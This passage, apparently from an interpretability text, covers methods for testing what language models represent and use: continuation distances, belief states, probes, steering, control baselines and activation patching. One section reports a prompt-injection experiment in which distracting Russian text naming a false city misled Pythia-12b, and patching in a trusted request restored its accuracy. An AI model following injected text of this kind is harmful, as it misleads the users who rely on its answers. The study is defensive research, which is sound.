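The second premise also requires a standard for deciding when two inputs differ in meaning. The usual standard is human judgement. People can say whether two sentences are paraphrases without looking at a model, so their labels provide an independent check. But a human label can mark a difference that the model doesn't represent. If a model has never learned which of two compounds melts first, a true and a false sentence about them may be equivalent for that model, and a probe that separates such sentences has probably found a confound.

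The alternative is to say that two contexts differ in meaning for a model if they lead it to expect different continuations. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2024), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, turned this idea into a measurement. They score a continuation t of m tokens, a₁ to aₘ, after a prompt s by

M(t | s) = (p(a₁ | s) · p(a₂ | s, a₁) · … · p(aₘ | s, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁))^(1/m),

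which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The distance between prompts u and v is then

d(u, v) = average of |ln M(t | u) − ln M(t | v)|,

where half the continuations come from each prompt. For example, if a two-token continuation has probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 after u, and 0.4 and 0.1 after v, its scores are 0.32 and 0.20, and it contributes 0.46 to the average. Liu and colleagues sample 20 continuations from each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long.

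The distance between paraphrases should be small. "The man used a sword to slice a plastic bottle" and "A man sliced a plastic bottle with a sword" have much the same likely continuations, while "A man is playing a flute" and "A dog is barking at a fly" do not. Liu and colleagues tested this more widely by comparing their distances with human similarity ratings on seven benchmarks.

| Model and method | Average rank correlation with human ratings |
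|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, next-token distribution only | 0.22 |
| Falcon-7B, probability of one sentence given the other | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, sampled continuations | 0.49 |
| Falcon-7B, sampled continuations | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-33B, sampled continuations | 0.67 |
| SimCSE-BERT, trained specifically to compare sentences | 0.76 |

The next-token distribution does badly because a common word such as "The" is often the most likely start of the next sentence, whatever the previous sentence meant. The comparison is not quite fair, because the next-token method uses cosine similarity instead of the distance above. But scores using Liu and colleagues' distance also generally rose as the continuations got longer.

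The two standards still disagree in places, because continuations depend on punctuation, style and format as well as content. "The dog ate the bone" means the same to a person with or without a full stop, but the full stop makes the model assign a higher probability to a capital letter coming next. Adding missing full stops raised Falcon-7B's average correlation from 0.60 to 0.66. When Liu and colleagues added "This sentence implies" to the end of every sentence, which directs the continuations towards content, LLaMA-13B's correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.78. However, this reintroduces human judgement, because the researcher has decided which continuations count.

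Continuations can also capture some directional relations, such as entailment. "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" entails "A dog is barking", so continuations that follow from the second sentence should also fit the first, but not necessarily the reverse. Liu and colleagues used this asymmetry to predict which of two sentences entails the other. With Falcon-7B they were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so the signal is real but weak.

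### Same next token, different later text

Phi-2 predicts "is" after both "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", and its predictions differ only after that word. Computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of prediction, gives an exact account of such cases. Its central concept is the belief state, the probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states of the source after seeing some of its output.

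Suppose a source emits 0, then 1, then the result of a fair coin toss, also 0 or 1, and repeats these three steps forever. An observer who knows this rule but starts watching at a random moment doesn't know which step comes next.

| Symbols seen so far | Next step is "0" | Next step is "1" | Next step is the coin | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the symbol after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
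| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The middle three columns give the belief state, which the observer updates by Bayes' rule after every symbol. A single 1 could have come from the "1" step, which always produces a 1, or from the coin, which does so half the time. The "1" step is therefore twice as likely to be the source, so the coin comes next with probability 2/3.

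After "0, 1" and after "1, 0", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions is zero. But the symbol after that is never 1 if the context was "0, 1", and is 1 three times out of four if it was "1, 0". The two contexts therefore differ in meaning by the continuation standard, and comparing only next-token distributions would miss this.

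The source has three hidden states, but an observer of it needs seven belief states. In four of those in the table, the observer has some uncertainty about the step, and in the other three the observer is certain of it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* that predicting a process can be much more complicated than generating it. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For some processes, these points form a fractal.

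Shai and colleagues found that transformers trained on next-token prediction represent belief states linearly in their residual stream, even when the predicted pattern is a fractal. A linear readout of the hidden states therefore recovers the observer's probabilities. Shai (2024) adds in *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety* that these belief states contain information about the entire future, not just the next token.

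Training doesn't strictly require this. After "1, 0", a transformer could store only what it needs to predict the next symbol, then use attention to reread the earlier symbols at the next step. The final hidden state doesn't have to distinguish "1, 0" from "0, 1", because it only has to produce the next-token distribution. This may be why Shai and colleagues found the belief states in the final residual stream in some cases and spread over several layers in others. A researcher who looked only at the last layer could miss a distinction that the model represents in earlier layers.

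Transformers do not always match an ideal observer exactly, either. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that intermediate representations in simple settings form fractals closely related to the ideal ones but distinct from them. They attribute the difference to the transformer's architecture, which constrains how it can update beliefs.

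The table compares the standards on the pairs discussed so far.

| Pair of contexts | Human judgement | Next token | Longer continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sword sentences | Same | Uninformative | Similar |
| "The dog ate the bone", with and without a full stop | Same | Different | Different |
| "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan" | Different | Same | Different |
| "0, 1" and "1, 0" | None | Same | Different |

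Longer continuations seem to be a better standard than human labels for deciding what a model distinguishes, because they reflect the model's predictions rather than people's knowledge. Human labels are still needed to identify what a distinction is about. A sensible approach is to state the hypothesis in human terms, then check whether the model also predicts different text on the two sides of the distinction.

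### The Shape of Beliefs

An exact belief state requires a known source, and nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary English. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving a pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B, lists of numbers such as "533,460,689,432", drawn from a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. The model has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, so they could compare its next-token distribution after a comma directly with the true distribution.

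After about 100 numbers, the two distributions match closely. A histogram of only 100 numbers is still ragged, so Sarfati and colleagues infer that the model is predisposed to expect a normal distribution. They describe the model as holding a belief about the mean and standard deviation, and look for that belief in the hidden states at the commas.

They first varied the mean from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100. At layer 14, the second to last, the hidden states formed a smooth curve. They then fixed the mean at 500 and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200, which gave a second curve roughly perpendicular to the first. Similar curves appeared in other Llama models and in the OLMo and LFM families. However, adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new standard deviation failed to predict where the hidden states lie when both change.

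Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify which of nine means had generated a list. On held-out data, accuracy rose from 87 per cent at the first layer to 99 per cent at the last. Guessing would give 11 per cent. The direction a probe used changed gradually with the mean, so a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs of means further away, such as 400 and 450. Sarfati and colleagues call such a family of probes a linear field probe.

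A probe might be accurate at the first layer because lists with a mean of 300 contain different tokens from lists with a mean of 700. An attention head that averaged the embeddings of earlier numbers could give the probe most of the information it needs. That average would be a surface feature of the prompt, not yet an expectation about the next number.

Another experiment helps to show whether the hidden states follow the model's predictions or the average of the numbers in the prompt. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300, and the rest had a mean of 700. After the change, the mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700, while their standard deviation increased and took about 300 numbers to return to normal. By then the average of all the numbers in the prompt was only 392, but the hidden states had moved to the region for a mean of 700. They therefore follow the model's predictions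 rather than a plain average, though an average weighted towards recent numbers would also fit this result.

The model's predictions also differ from those of an ideal observer who assumes the source never changes. After those 300 numbers, that observer would predict a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196. When the source switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster to the later switches, which suggests its predictions had begun to allow for them.

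For the steering experiments, Sarfati and colleagues started from last-layer hidden states for a mean of 300 and tried to make the model predict a mean of 500. The standard method adds a multiple of the difference between two averages:

h + α (average for 700 − average for 300).

Moving the hidden states in a straight line raised the predicted mean, but it also made the predictions much more spread out than they should have been. Moving them along the curve through the average hidden states for intermediate means kept the standard deviation close to 100. Similarly, when steering with probes, a fixed direction widened the distribution, while a direction that changed along with the probes kept the width roughly constant, but only for means between 300 and 500. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that a single direction often does not adequately describe a concept.

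The steering result may say less about curved beliefs than it appears to. It concerns the last layer, after which only normalisation and the unembedding remain. Under a normal distribution, the log-probability of a number k is −(k − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging the log-probabilities for means of 300 and 700 gives

−((k − 300)² + (k − 700)²)/4σ² = −(k − 500)²/2σ² + constant,

which is exactly a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the original standard deviation. Because the unembedding is linear, the point halfway between the two hidden states should produce nearly this result. (Normalisation could make the distribution narrower, but not wider.) A straight path would therefore have worked if the model's two predictions had been exactly normal.

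The extra width probably comes from the tails. Under a normal distribution with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the log-probability of 300 is 8 below the peak. If the model's scores stopped falling at 5 below the peak, then halfway along the straight path 300 would be 0.61 times as probable as 500, compared with 0.14 times for a true normal distribution. So the straight path may fail because the model scores very unlikely numbers imprecisely. Averaging the logits of the two unsteered predictions would show whether this explains the extra width.

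An independent researcher later reproduced most of the findings, including the curves, the response to a switch and both kinds of steering. The main exception was a test of whether the probe for one mean can be constructed from the probes for its neighbours. The constructed probes resembled the trained ones far less than in the original paper, even with the original code. The paper also reported that the probes use fewer dimensions at the last layer, but this drop disappeared when the researcher used a different training algorithm. The drop is therefore at least partly a result of how the probes were trained.

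The first three premises are fairly well supported here, since the hidden states vary with the mean, follow the model's expectations and allow accurate predictions on held-out data. But as Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence is limited to numbers, and such continuous quantities are harder to find in ordinary language.

### Why the months form a circle

The calendar is one place where ordinary language has a natural coordinate. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, and Karkada and colleagues derive this shape from word counts. They begin with word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In a good approximation to the word2vec algorithm, the inner product of the vectors for words i and j is close to

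M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)),

where P(i, j) is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual frequencies. M is positive if the words appear together more often than chance would predict.

For two months, M depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. April and May have about the same value as October and November. In a 12-by-12 table of these values, each row is therefore the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. If x numbers the months from 0 to 11, the vector for month x has coordinates

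a₁ cos(2πx/12), a₁ sin(2πx/12), a₂ cos(4πx/12), a₂ sin(4πx/12), …

M falls smoothly as the months get further apart, so a₁ is the largest coefficient. Plotting the two leading coordinates therefore gives a circle with the months in calendar order. The later terms add ripples in further dimensions.

Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia match this prediction, except that "May" is out of place because it is also a verb. Hidden states in Gemma 2 2B, where the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, match it too, and the circle becomes more regular in later layers. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the derivation to other kinds of symmetry and explains why embeddings of musical chords reproduce the circle of fifths.

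The circle derived from word counts appears to reflect something of what the months mean, and not only how often writers mention neighbouring months together. Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how often months occur together by setting M to zero for every pair of months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. Other words had supplied the missing information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

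The circle therefore reflects the time of year, which affects much of the vocabulary. This is a difference in meaning by the continuation standard, because a model should predict different words for a text set in December than for one set in August. The statistical difference is how a model can learn that the season matters.

### Ten unrelated words in a circle

Jamie Simon, a former labmate of Karkada's, bet him a beer that unrelated words could form an equally convincing circle. Simon (2026), in *How to win a beer with high-dimensional statistics*, describes how he won. The vocabulary had 25,000 words, which gives about 3 × 10³⁷ possible sets of ten words. He guessed that about one in 3¹⁰ (59,049) random sets would form a decent circle. If so, the vocabulary contains more than 10³² such sets.

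Simon first drew tens of thousands of random sets of words and kept the most circular, which was only borderline circular. He then improved a set step by step, each time dropping the word that fitted worst and choosing the best replacement from the whole vocabulary. Finally, he changed the target from a circular plot to a table of inner products in which each row is a shifted copy of the previous one. The search took an afternoon with a coding agent and produced a clear circle of ten words with no apparent connection.

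The wave pattern in the imitation's inner products was less than half as strong as in the months'. Simon doubts that the method would work for 50 words, though he didn't try very hard. It therefore probably could not imitate the curve that Karkada and colleagues found for the years from 1700 to 2020. He concludes that a search for a particular shape will find false matches unless the shape is too demanding to occur by chance. He thinks this rules out some algorithms for finding features automatically.

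### Controls against false matches

The months pass a test that Simon's words cannot, because the calendar fixed both the words and their order before anyone looked at the embeddings. Twelve items can go around a circle in 11!/2, or about 20 million, orders, ignoring rotation and direction. So even if any 12 words would form a circle, the months would rarely appear in the right order by chance. A circle of weekdays would be weaker evidence, since seven items have only 360 possible orders.

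Fixing a hypothesis in advance also means fixing the layer and token position. A researcher who tests 100 possible properties at each of 32 layers, and accepts any result that has a 1 per cent probability of occurring by chance, should expect about 32 false matches even if the model represents none of the properties. Researchers can still search for the most promising layer if they then test the result on a separate set of prompts.

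A random-label baseline shows how large a difference chance can produce. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the analysis many times and checks that the real result exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. If the analysis included a search, every repetition must include it too. Suppose Simon had shuffled only his final ten words around the circle. Ten words have 181,440 possible orders, so the one he found would have looked highly significant. Searching again for ten other words would be a fairer comparison and would probably produce circles just as good.

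Held-out tests work best with new inputs for which the hypothesis makes a definite prediction. With the months, a researcher could find the plane of the circle from 11 of them and check whether the twelfth falls between its neighbours, or whether "ski" falls on the winter side. Simon's circle gives no prediction for an eleventh word. New prompts should also differ in wording, since "The month of the year is" could itself affect every hidden state. In the number task, all the commas from one list should go into either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring hidden states from the same list have nearly the same history. Training the network again from different random weights tests whether the distinction is peculiar to one network.

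A test can separate surface features from meaning by using examples where the two conflict. The years 1799 and 1800 are one year apart but share only their first digit, while 1799 and 1899 are a century apart but share three digits. If a model's hidden states for 1799 are closer to those for 1899 at an early layer and closer to those for 1800 at a later one, the representation has shifted from spelling towards time. A single triple could give this result by chance, so the test should use many, with the same wording and number of tokens in every prompt.

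## Testing whether the model uses the difference

A model can represent a distinction in its hidden states without using it. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state, x and y, are both 1 for Spanish text and 0 for French text, but the later layers read only x to predict the next word. A probe that reads y identifies the language perfectly, even on new texts, but changing y has no effect on the output. We should expect leftovers like y in a residual stream, where a number the model needed at layer 5 may still be readable at layer 25.

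To find out whether the model uses a distinction, researchers change the hidden state and let the remaining layers run. They do this in three main ways.

### Patching, removing and swapping

Activation patching needs two prompts, such as "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of France is". The researcher runs the Italy prompt and stores its hidden state at one layer and position, then runs the France prompt, replacing the hidden state at the same layer and position with the stored one. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the stored state contained enough information to change it. The result doesn't show which part of the state was responsible, because patching replaces all of it.

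If the answer stays Paris, the state may not contain the country at that layer, or the later layers may get the country from somewhere else. Patching the state at "is" in layer 2 would not change the answer if attention fetches the country only at layer 10, because attention would still fetch France. Patching can also come too late, as at "dog" in Phi-2, where the information had already moved to "was".

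Removing a direction tests a more specific hypothesis. For a direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h + (m − v · h) v,

where m is the average of v · h over many texts. All states then have the same value along v, and everything at right angles to v stays as it was. A change in the output shows that the model needs something along v, though one direction can carry several things, and the concept under study may not be the one that matters. If the output doesn't change, the model may not use v, or it may have a second copy of the information.

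The third method swaps one concept's component for another's. In the version from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the matrix V has two columns, the Jacobian lens directions for the two concepts. The coordinates of the hidden state along them are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and the new state is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. If a state has 5 units of France and 1 of China, it ends up with 1 of France and 5 of China. A successful swap is strong evidence, because it has to produce a particular new answer, such as Beijing, and a merely damaged state would rarely do that. A failed swap is harder to interpret. The model may use the concept in a form that the chosen directions don't capture.

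All three methods can produce states that the model would never reach by itself, and its response to those states may be poor evidence of how it normally works. For example, setting the component along v to zero produces such a state if the component is always between 8 and 12. Replacing the component with its average is safer, but if the cloud has clusters at −5 and 5, the average falls in the empty space between them. Resampling uses a value the model produced on another text, but that value can still be abnormal in combination with the rest of the state. Suppose two components each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. Allowing for the correlation, a state at (2, 2) is about 2 standard deviations from the centre. Replacing one of the values with −2 puts it 12.6 standard deviations away, although −2 and 2 are both ordinary values.

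Patching a whole state keeps its components consistent with one another, but not with the states at other positions. A useful control is to patch between two prompts that should give the same answer, since any change in the output then shows how much the patch itself disrupts the model.

### Do the lens's directions matter to the model?

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same directions as the model. They defined a direction's influence as the average KL divergence between the output before and after removing it. Using a sample of 131,072 tokens, they searched for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed each direction from the model's own hidden states and ran the later layers.

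At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the influence of a direction on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model. The reverse did not hold as clearly, because even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This may be because the experiment removed each direction at every position at once. In the model, attention can carry the effects from one position to another, while the lens reads each position separately.

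The correlation probably overstates how much the lens and the model have in common. Removing a direction tends to have a larger effect on anything computed from the hidden states when the states vary more along that direction. The effects on two unrelated computations could therefore be somewhat correlated. Comparing only directions with similar variance would show how much of the correlation remains.

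Belrose and colleagues' other test resampled ten directions at a time in Pythia 160M and, unusually, compared whole distributions. For each token v, let Δq(v) be the change in its log-probability under the lens and Δp(v) the change in its log-probability in the model's output. Their measure is equivalent to the correlation between Δq and Δp across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability in the output.

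However, a correlation doesn't measure how large the model's response is. Suppose an intervention lowers the lens's log-probability for Paris by 1, raises London's by 1 and leaves Rome's unchanged, while the model's own log-probabilities change by −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The correlation is perfect, although the model's changes are only a tenth as large. The test can therefore confirm that the output moves in the direction the lens indicates, but not that it moves as far.

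### Moving a request from one prompt to another

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, patched hidden states between prompts that each contain a context and a request. For example, one prompt tells a story about Christopher, a vet in Valencia, and asks for the city. A second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for his name. They ran the second prompt but replaced the hidden state at its last token with the last-token state from the first prompt. In Pythia-2.8b, the result depended on which layer they patched.

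| Layer of the patch | Answer | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | The patch has no effect |
| 15–16 | Paris | The first request applies to the second story |
| After 27 | Valencia | The patch overwrites the answer |

The middle row matters most because neither prompt would normally produce "Paris". At that depth, the last token's state must contain the request in a form that later layers can apply to a different story. The change from layer 14 to layer 15 was abrupt. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model works out the request earlier, at the tokens of the question, and that attention then copies it to the last token.

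The researchers repeated the experiment on 15 tasks, including translation and code, and 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They kept the 106 model-task pairs where the model was normally right more than 70 per cent of the time. In 98 of them, patching at the best layer gave the transferred answer a probability at least 70 per cent as high as the model normally gives a correct answer. The failures included large models on a simple pattern-copying task. The transfer also worked between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with the question after it, so the state stores more than the layout of the text.

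To check that the patch had not triggered some abnormal process, Variengien and Winsor wrote a reference prompt that combined the second story with the first request. In Pythia-2.8b, the direct effects and attention patterns of the later components differed by less than 12 per cent between the patched run and the run on the reference prompt. The patched model therefore seems to find the answer much as it normally would.

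The division between reading the request and finding the answer appears only at the level of whole layers. Some attention heads retrieved the city only if it had a particular name, such as one head in layer 22 that did so for Cusco. Removing that head while the model processes a story about Valencia would probably change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the head plays no part in the task.

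Variengien and Winsor also used the patch to defend against prompt injection. They inserted a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, that named a false city. This reduced the accuracy of Pythia-12b to 15.5 per cent, and patching in the request from a single trusted prompt raised it to 97.5 per cent. Without the distracting text, the patch lowered accuracy only from 100 to 98 per cent.

The same experiment shows why a null result does not rule out a different mechanism. When the distracting text named a false city, patching in the trusted request changed Pythia-12b's answer in 85.5 per cent of cases, so the model had not been following the question. When the text named the correct city, the patch changed the answer in only 14 per cent of cases. The model could still have been copying the city from the Russian text, since copying and following the question now gave the same answer. Patching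 in the other direction, from the distracting prompt to the trusted one, changed the trusted answer in 29 per cent of cases, but it also did so in 21 per cent of cases for a harmless distractor, so it could not reliably distinguish copying from following the question.

### Spanish, French and a spider

Patching a whole state shows that the request is somewhere in it. Gurnee and colleagues tried to change one concept at a time with the Jacobian lens swap. One of their prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" at intermediate layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

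On 50 factual prompts of this kind, the swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. However, the direction for "ant" might partly encode "6", so the swap could be inserting the answer rather than the animal. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly at different depths. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

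They then tested how widely the model uses one concept by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Each answer changed to the one for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded (40 per cent), and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction, especially for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers somewhere else, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the number words, but the failed swaps don't show which.

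Another experiment used eight passages whose language was clear but never stated. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the language for another at the question's tokens. These are the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped "Spanish" for "French".

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
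| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

The other passages gave the same pattern. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks, so the lens alone would not have shown which tasks depend on it. When the model continues the passage, it can still read the Spanish words directly, because the swap affected only the question. It could have read them for the question about authors too, but its answer followed the swapped language. The model therefore seems to get the language from different places for different tasks.

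A similar experiment on line length is less informative. The text had lines of 40 to 49 characters, and the swap changed numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties. When asked for the length, the model output "65" instead of "46", but when it continued the text, it still broke the line at the same point. The lens showed almost no number words while the model continued the text, so there was little to swap. The null result confirms that the model doesn't use those directions to break lines, which the readout had already suggested.

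Gurnee and colleagues also asked how much of a statistical difference the model uses. For each unspoken concept, they averaged the hidden states over prompts that imply it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split this difference into a combination of 25 lens directions, which made up about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 prompts, swapping only the lens part changed the answer as expected 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values.

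So most of the difference between two averages may have little effect on the answer. Part of this result follows from the method, since the Jacobian lens picks out directions to which the output is sensitive. But the size of a gap between two clouds is a poor guide to how much it affects the answer.

### Linearly separable, but used linearly?

The swap treats a concept as a component that can be exchanged without changing anything else. This may fail even if a linear probe identifies the concept perfectly. Suppose two features, x and y, are each 0 or 1, and the later layers add x · y to the score of an answer. A probe can read both features without error. But if both start at 0, changing either one alone does nothing, while changing both adds 1. A researcher who tested one feature at a time would conclude that the model uses neither.

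Linear separability describes only where two groups of states lie. A model uses a feature linearly only if the feature's effect on the output scores is proportional to the change in the feature and adds to the effects of other features. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) argue that instructions are linearly separable but not linearly used.

*Tracing Task-Relevant Distributions Through the Layers of a Language Model* studies OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, in a base version and two versions trained to follow instructions. Some of the tasks share the same questions and differ only in the instruction. For example, the model reads an adjective and has to give either its antonym or its comparative form. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of the instruction, using 200 rephrasings of each instruction. A linear probe identified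 the task from these states with more than 98 per cent accuracy.

To test whether the model uses these states, the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a single filler token and kept the question. They then patched the original instruction's last state into the filler token, at one layer or at two layers at once. They measured the change in the correct answer's logit and in its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on.

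Patching two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of patching each one alone, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues call superadditivity. In the clearest case, where the 1-billion-parameter base model had to decide whether an animal can fly, patching layers 4 and 8 together raised the average reciprocal rank by 0.17. Patching either layer alone was not among the ten best results, the smallest of which was an increase of 0.05, so their separate effects add up to about 0.11 at most.

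However, reciprocal rank can make additive effects look superadditive. Suppose the correct answer starts in 100th place, and each patch divides its rank by ten. Either patch alone raises the reciprocal rank by 0.09, but both together raise it by 0.99, even though each patch still only divides the rank by ten. Logits avoid this problem, and patching two layers sometimes raises the logit by less than the sum of the separate effects. In one fine-tuned model, on a task about whether an indirect reply means yes or no, patching layer 13 raised the answer's logit by 0.29 and patching layer 14 raised it by 0.10. Patching both raised it by 0.31, less than the sum of 0.39.

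The significance tests don't answer this question. For each of 100 samples, Bigoulaeva and colleagues recorded a 1 if the effect of two layers at least equalled the sum of their separate effects, and a 0 otherwise. They report p-values near zero for almost every pair of layers. But the published t-values match a comparison of the average score with 50, apparently a percentage, instead of the correct 0.5. An average of zeros and ones can't exceed 1, so every result looks highly significant. Even a pair that scored 1 on exactly half the samples would get a t-value of −985.

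Working backwards from these values gives the actual pass rates. The paper highlights layers 3 and 7 for the question about flying, but this pair passed on only 39 of 100 samples in the 1-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning. For antonyms in the same model, layers 3 and 15 passed on 95. But layer 15 is the last layer, so a patch at the filler token there cannot affect any other position. The two layers together scored the same as layer 3 alone, 0.14, and the test counts a tie as a pass.

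Non-linear interaction is still plausible, since attention and MLPs are both non-linear, and the average for layers 4 and 8 suggests it. A better test would measure logits relative to those of the competing answers, count ties separately and vary the strength of each patch. The probe's 98 per cent accuracy shows that the states differ by task, and the patches show that the states can help with the answer, but it is still unclear whether their effects are additive.

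The effects are also small. An increase of 0.17 is far from restoring the correct answer to first place, while Variengien and Winsor's patches usually preserved most of its probability. They patched the last token before the answer, where the model had already gathered the request. Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched the end of the instruction into a prompt that had lost all the other instruction tokens, so much of the instruction would be missing if the model spreads it over several tokens.

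Bigoulaeva and colleagues also propose that these states select which circuit, or set of components, the model uses to answer. They traced the strongest attention links from token to token and found that the active heads were similar across instructions in layers 0 to 3 but differed in later layers. This tracing involves no intervention, so to test the proposal they would have to change the instruction's state and check whether the active heads change too.

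### Predicting the whole output distribution

Most of these experiments score a single token, which can hide an incomplete change. Suppose a researcher swaps "France" for "China" in "The capital of France is" and predicts that the result will match the model's normal output for "The capital of China is". The score for one token could match that prediction even if the rest of the output doesn't.

| | Before the swap | Predicted | After the swap |
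|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Shanghai | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Beijing is now the top token, so the swap counts as a success. But Paris still has a probability of 0.40, which suggests that some information about France is reaching the output by another route. The swap reduced the KL divergence from the predicted distribution to the actual one from 2.34 nats to 0.48, closing about 80 per cent of the gap. Reporting both divergences shows how much of the output the researcher's explanation accounts for.

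Testing a traced answer distribution this way requires a prediction for each change. Suppose a lens at layer 20 gives Paris and London odds of two to one. The researcher first uses unmodified prompts to estimate how the odds at layer 20 relate to the odds in the output. The researcher then changes the hidden state until the lens gives odds of one to two, and compares the resulting output with the estimate. The prediction must also cover the rest of the vocabulary, because an intervention could produce the right odds while moving most of the probability to unrelated words. The layer must be early enough for later layers to process the change, because agreement at the last layer is guaranteed.

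For an activation distribution, the researcher shifts the hidden states of one group of prompts to where those of another group lie, and predicts that each output will match the output of the corresponding prompt in the second group. The researcher should compare outputs prompt by prompt, because averages can mislead. If the shift changes Paris to Beijing on half the prompts and does nothing on the rest, the average output is an even mixture that no single prompt produced. It is also useful to test shifts of several sizes, as the steering experiments with lists of numbers showed. In those experiments, moving the states in a straight line gave the right mean but too wide a distribution.

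Variengien and Winsor's design comes close to such a test. Their reference prompt already gives a full predicted distribution for each patched run, so the KL divergence between the predicted and patched distributions would measure the transfer over the whole vocabulary. Patching between prompts with the same request would show how much of that divergence comes from the patch itself.
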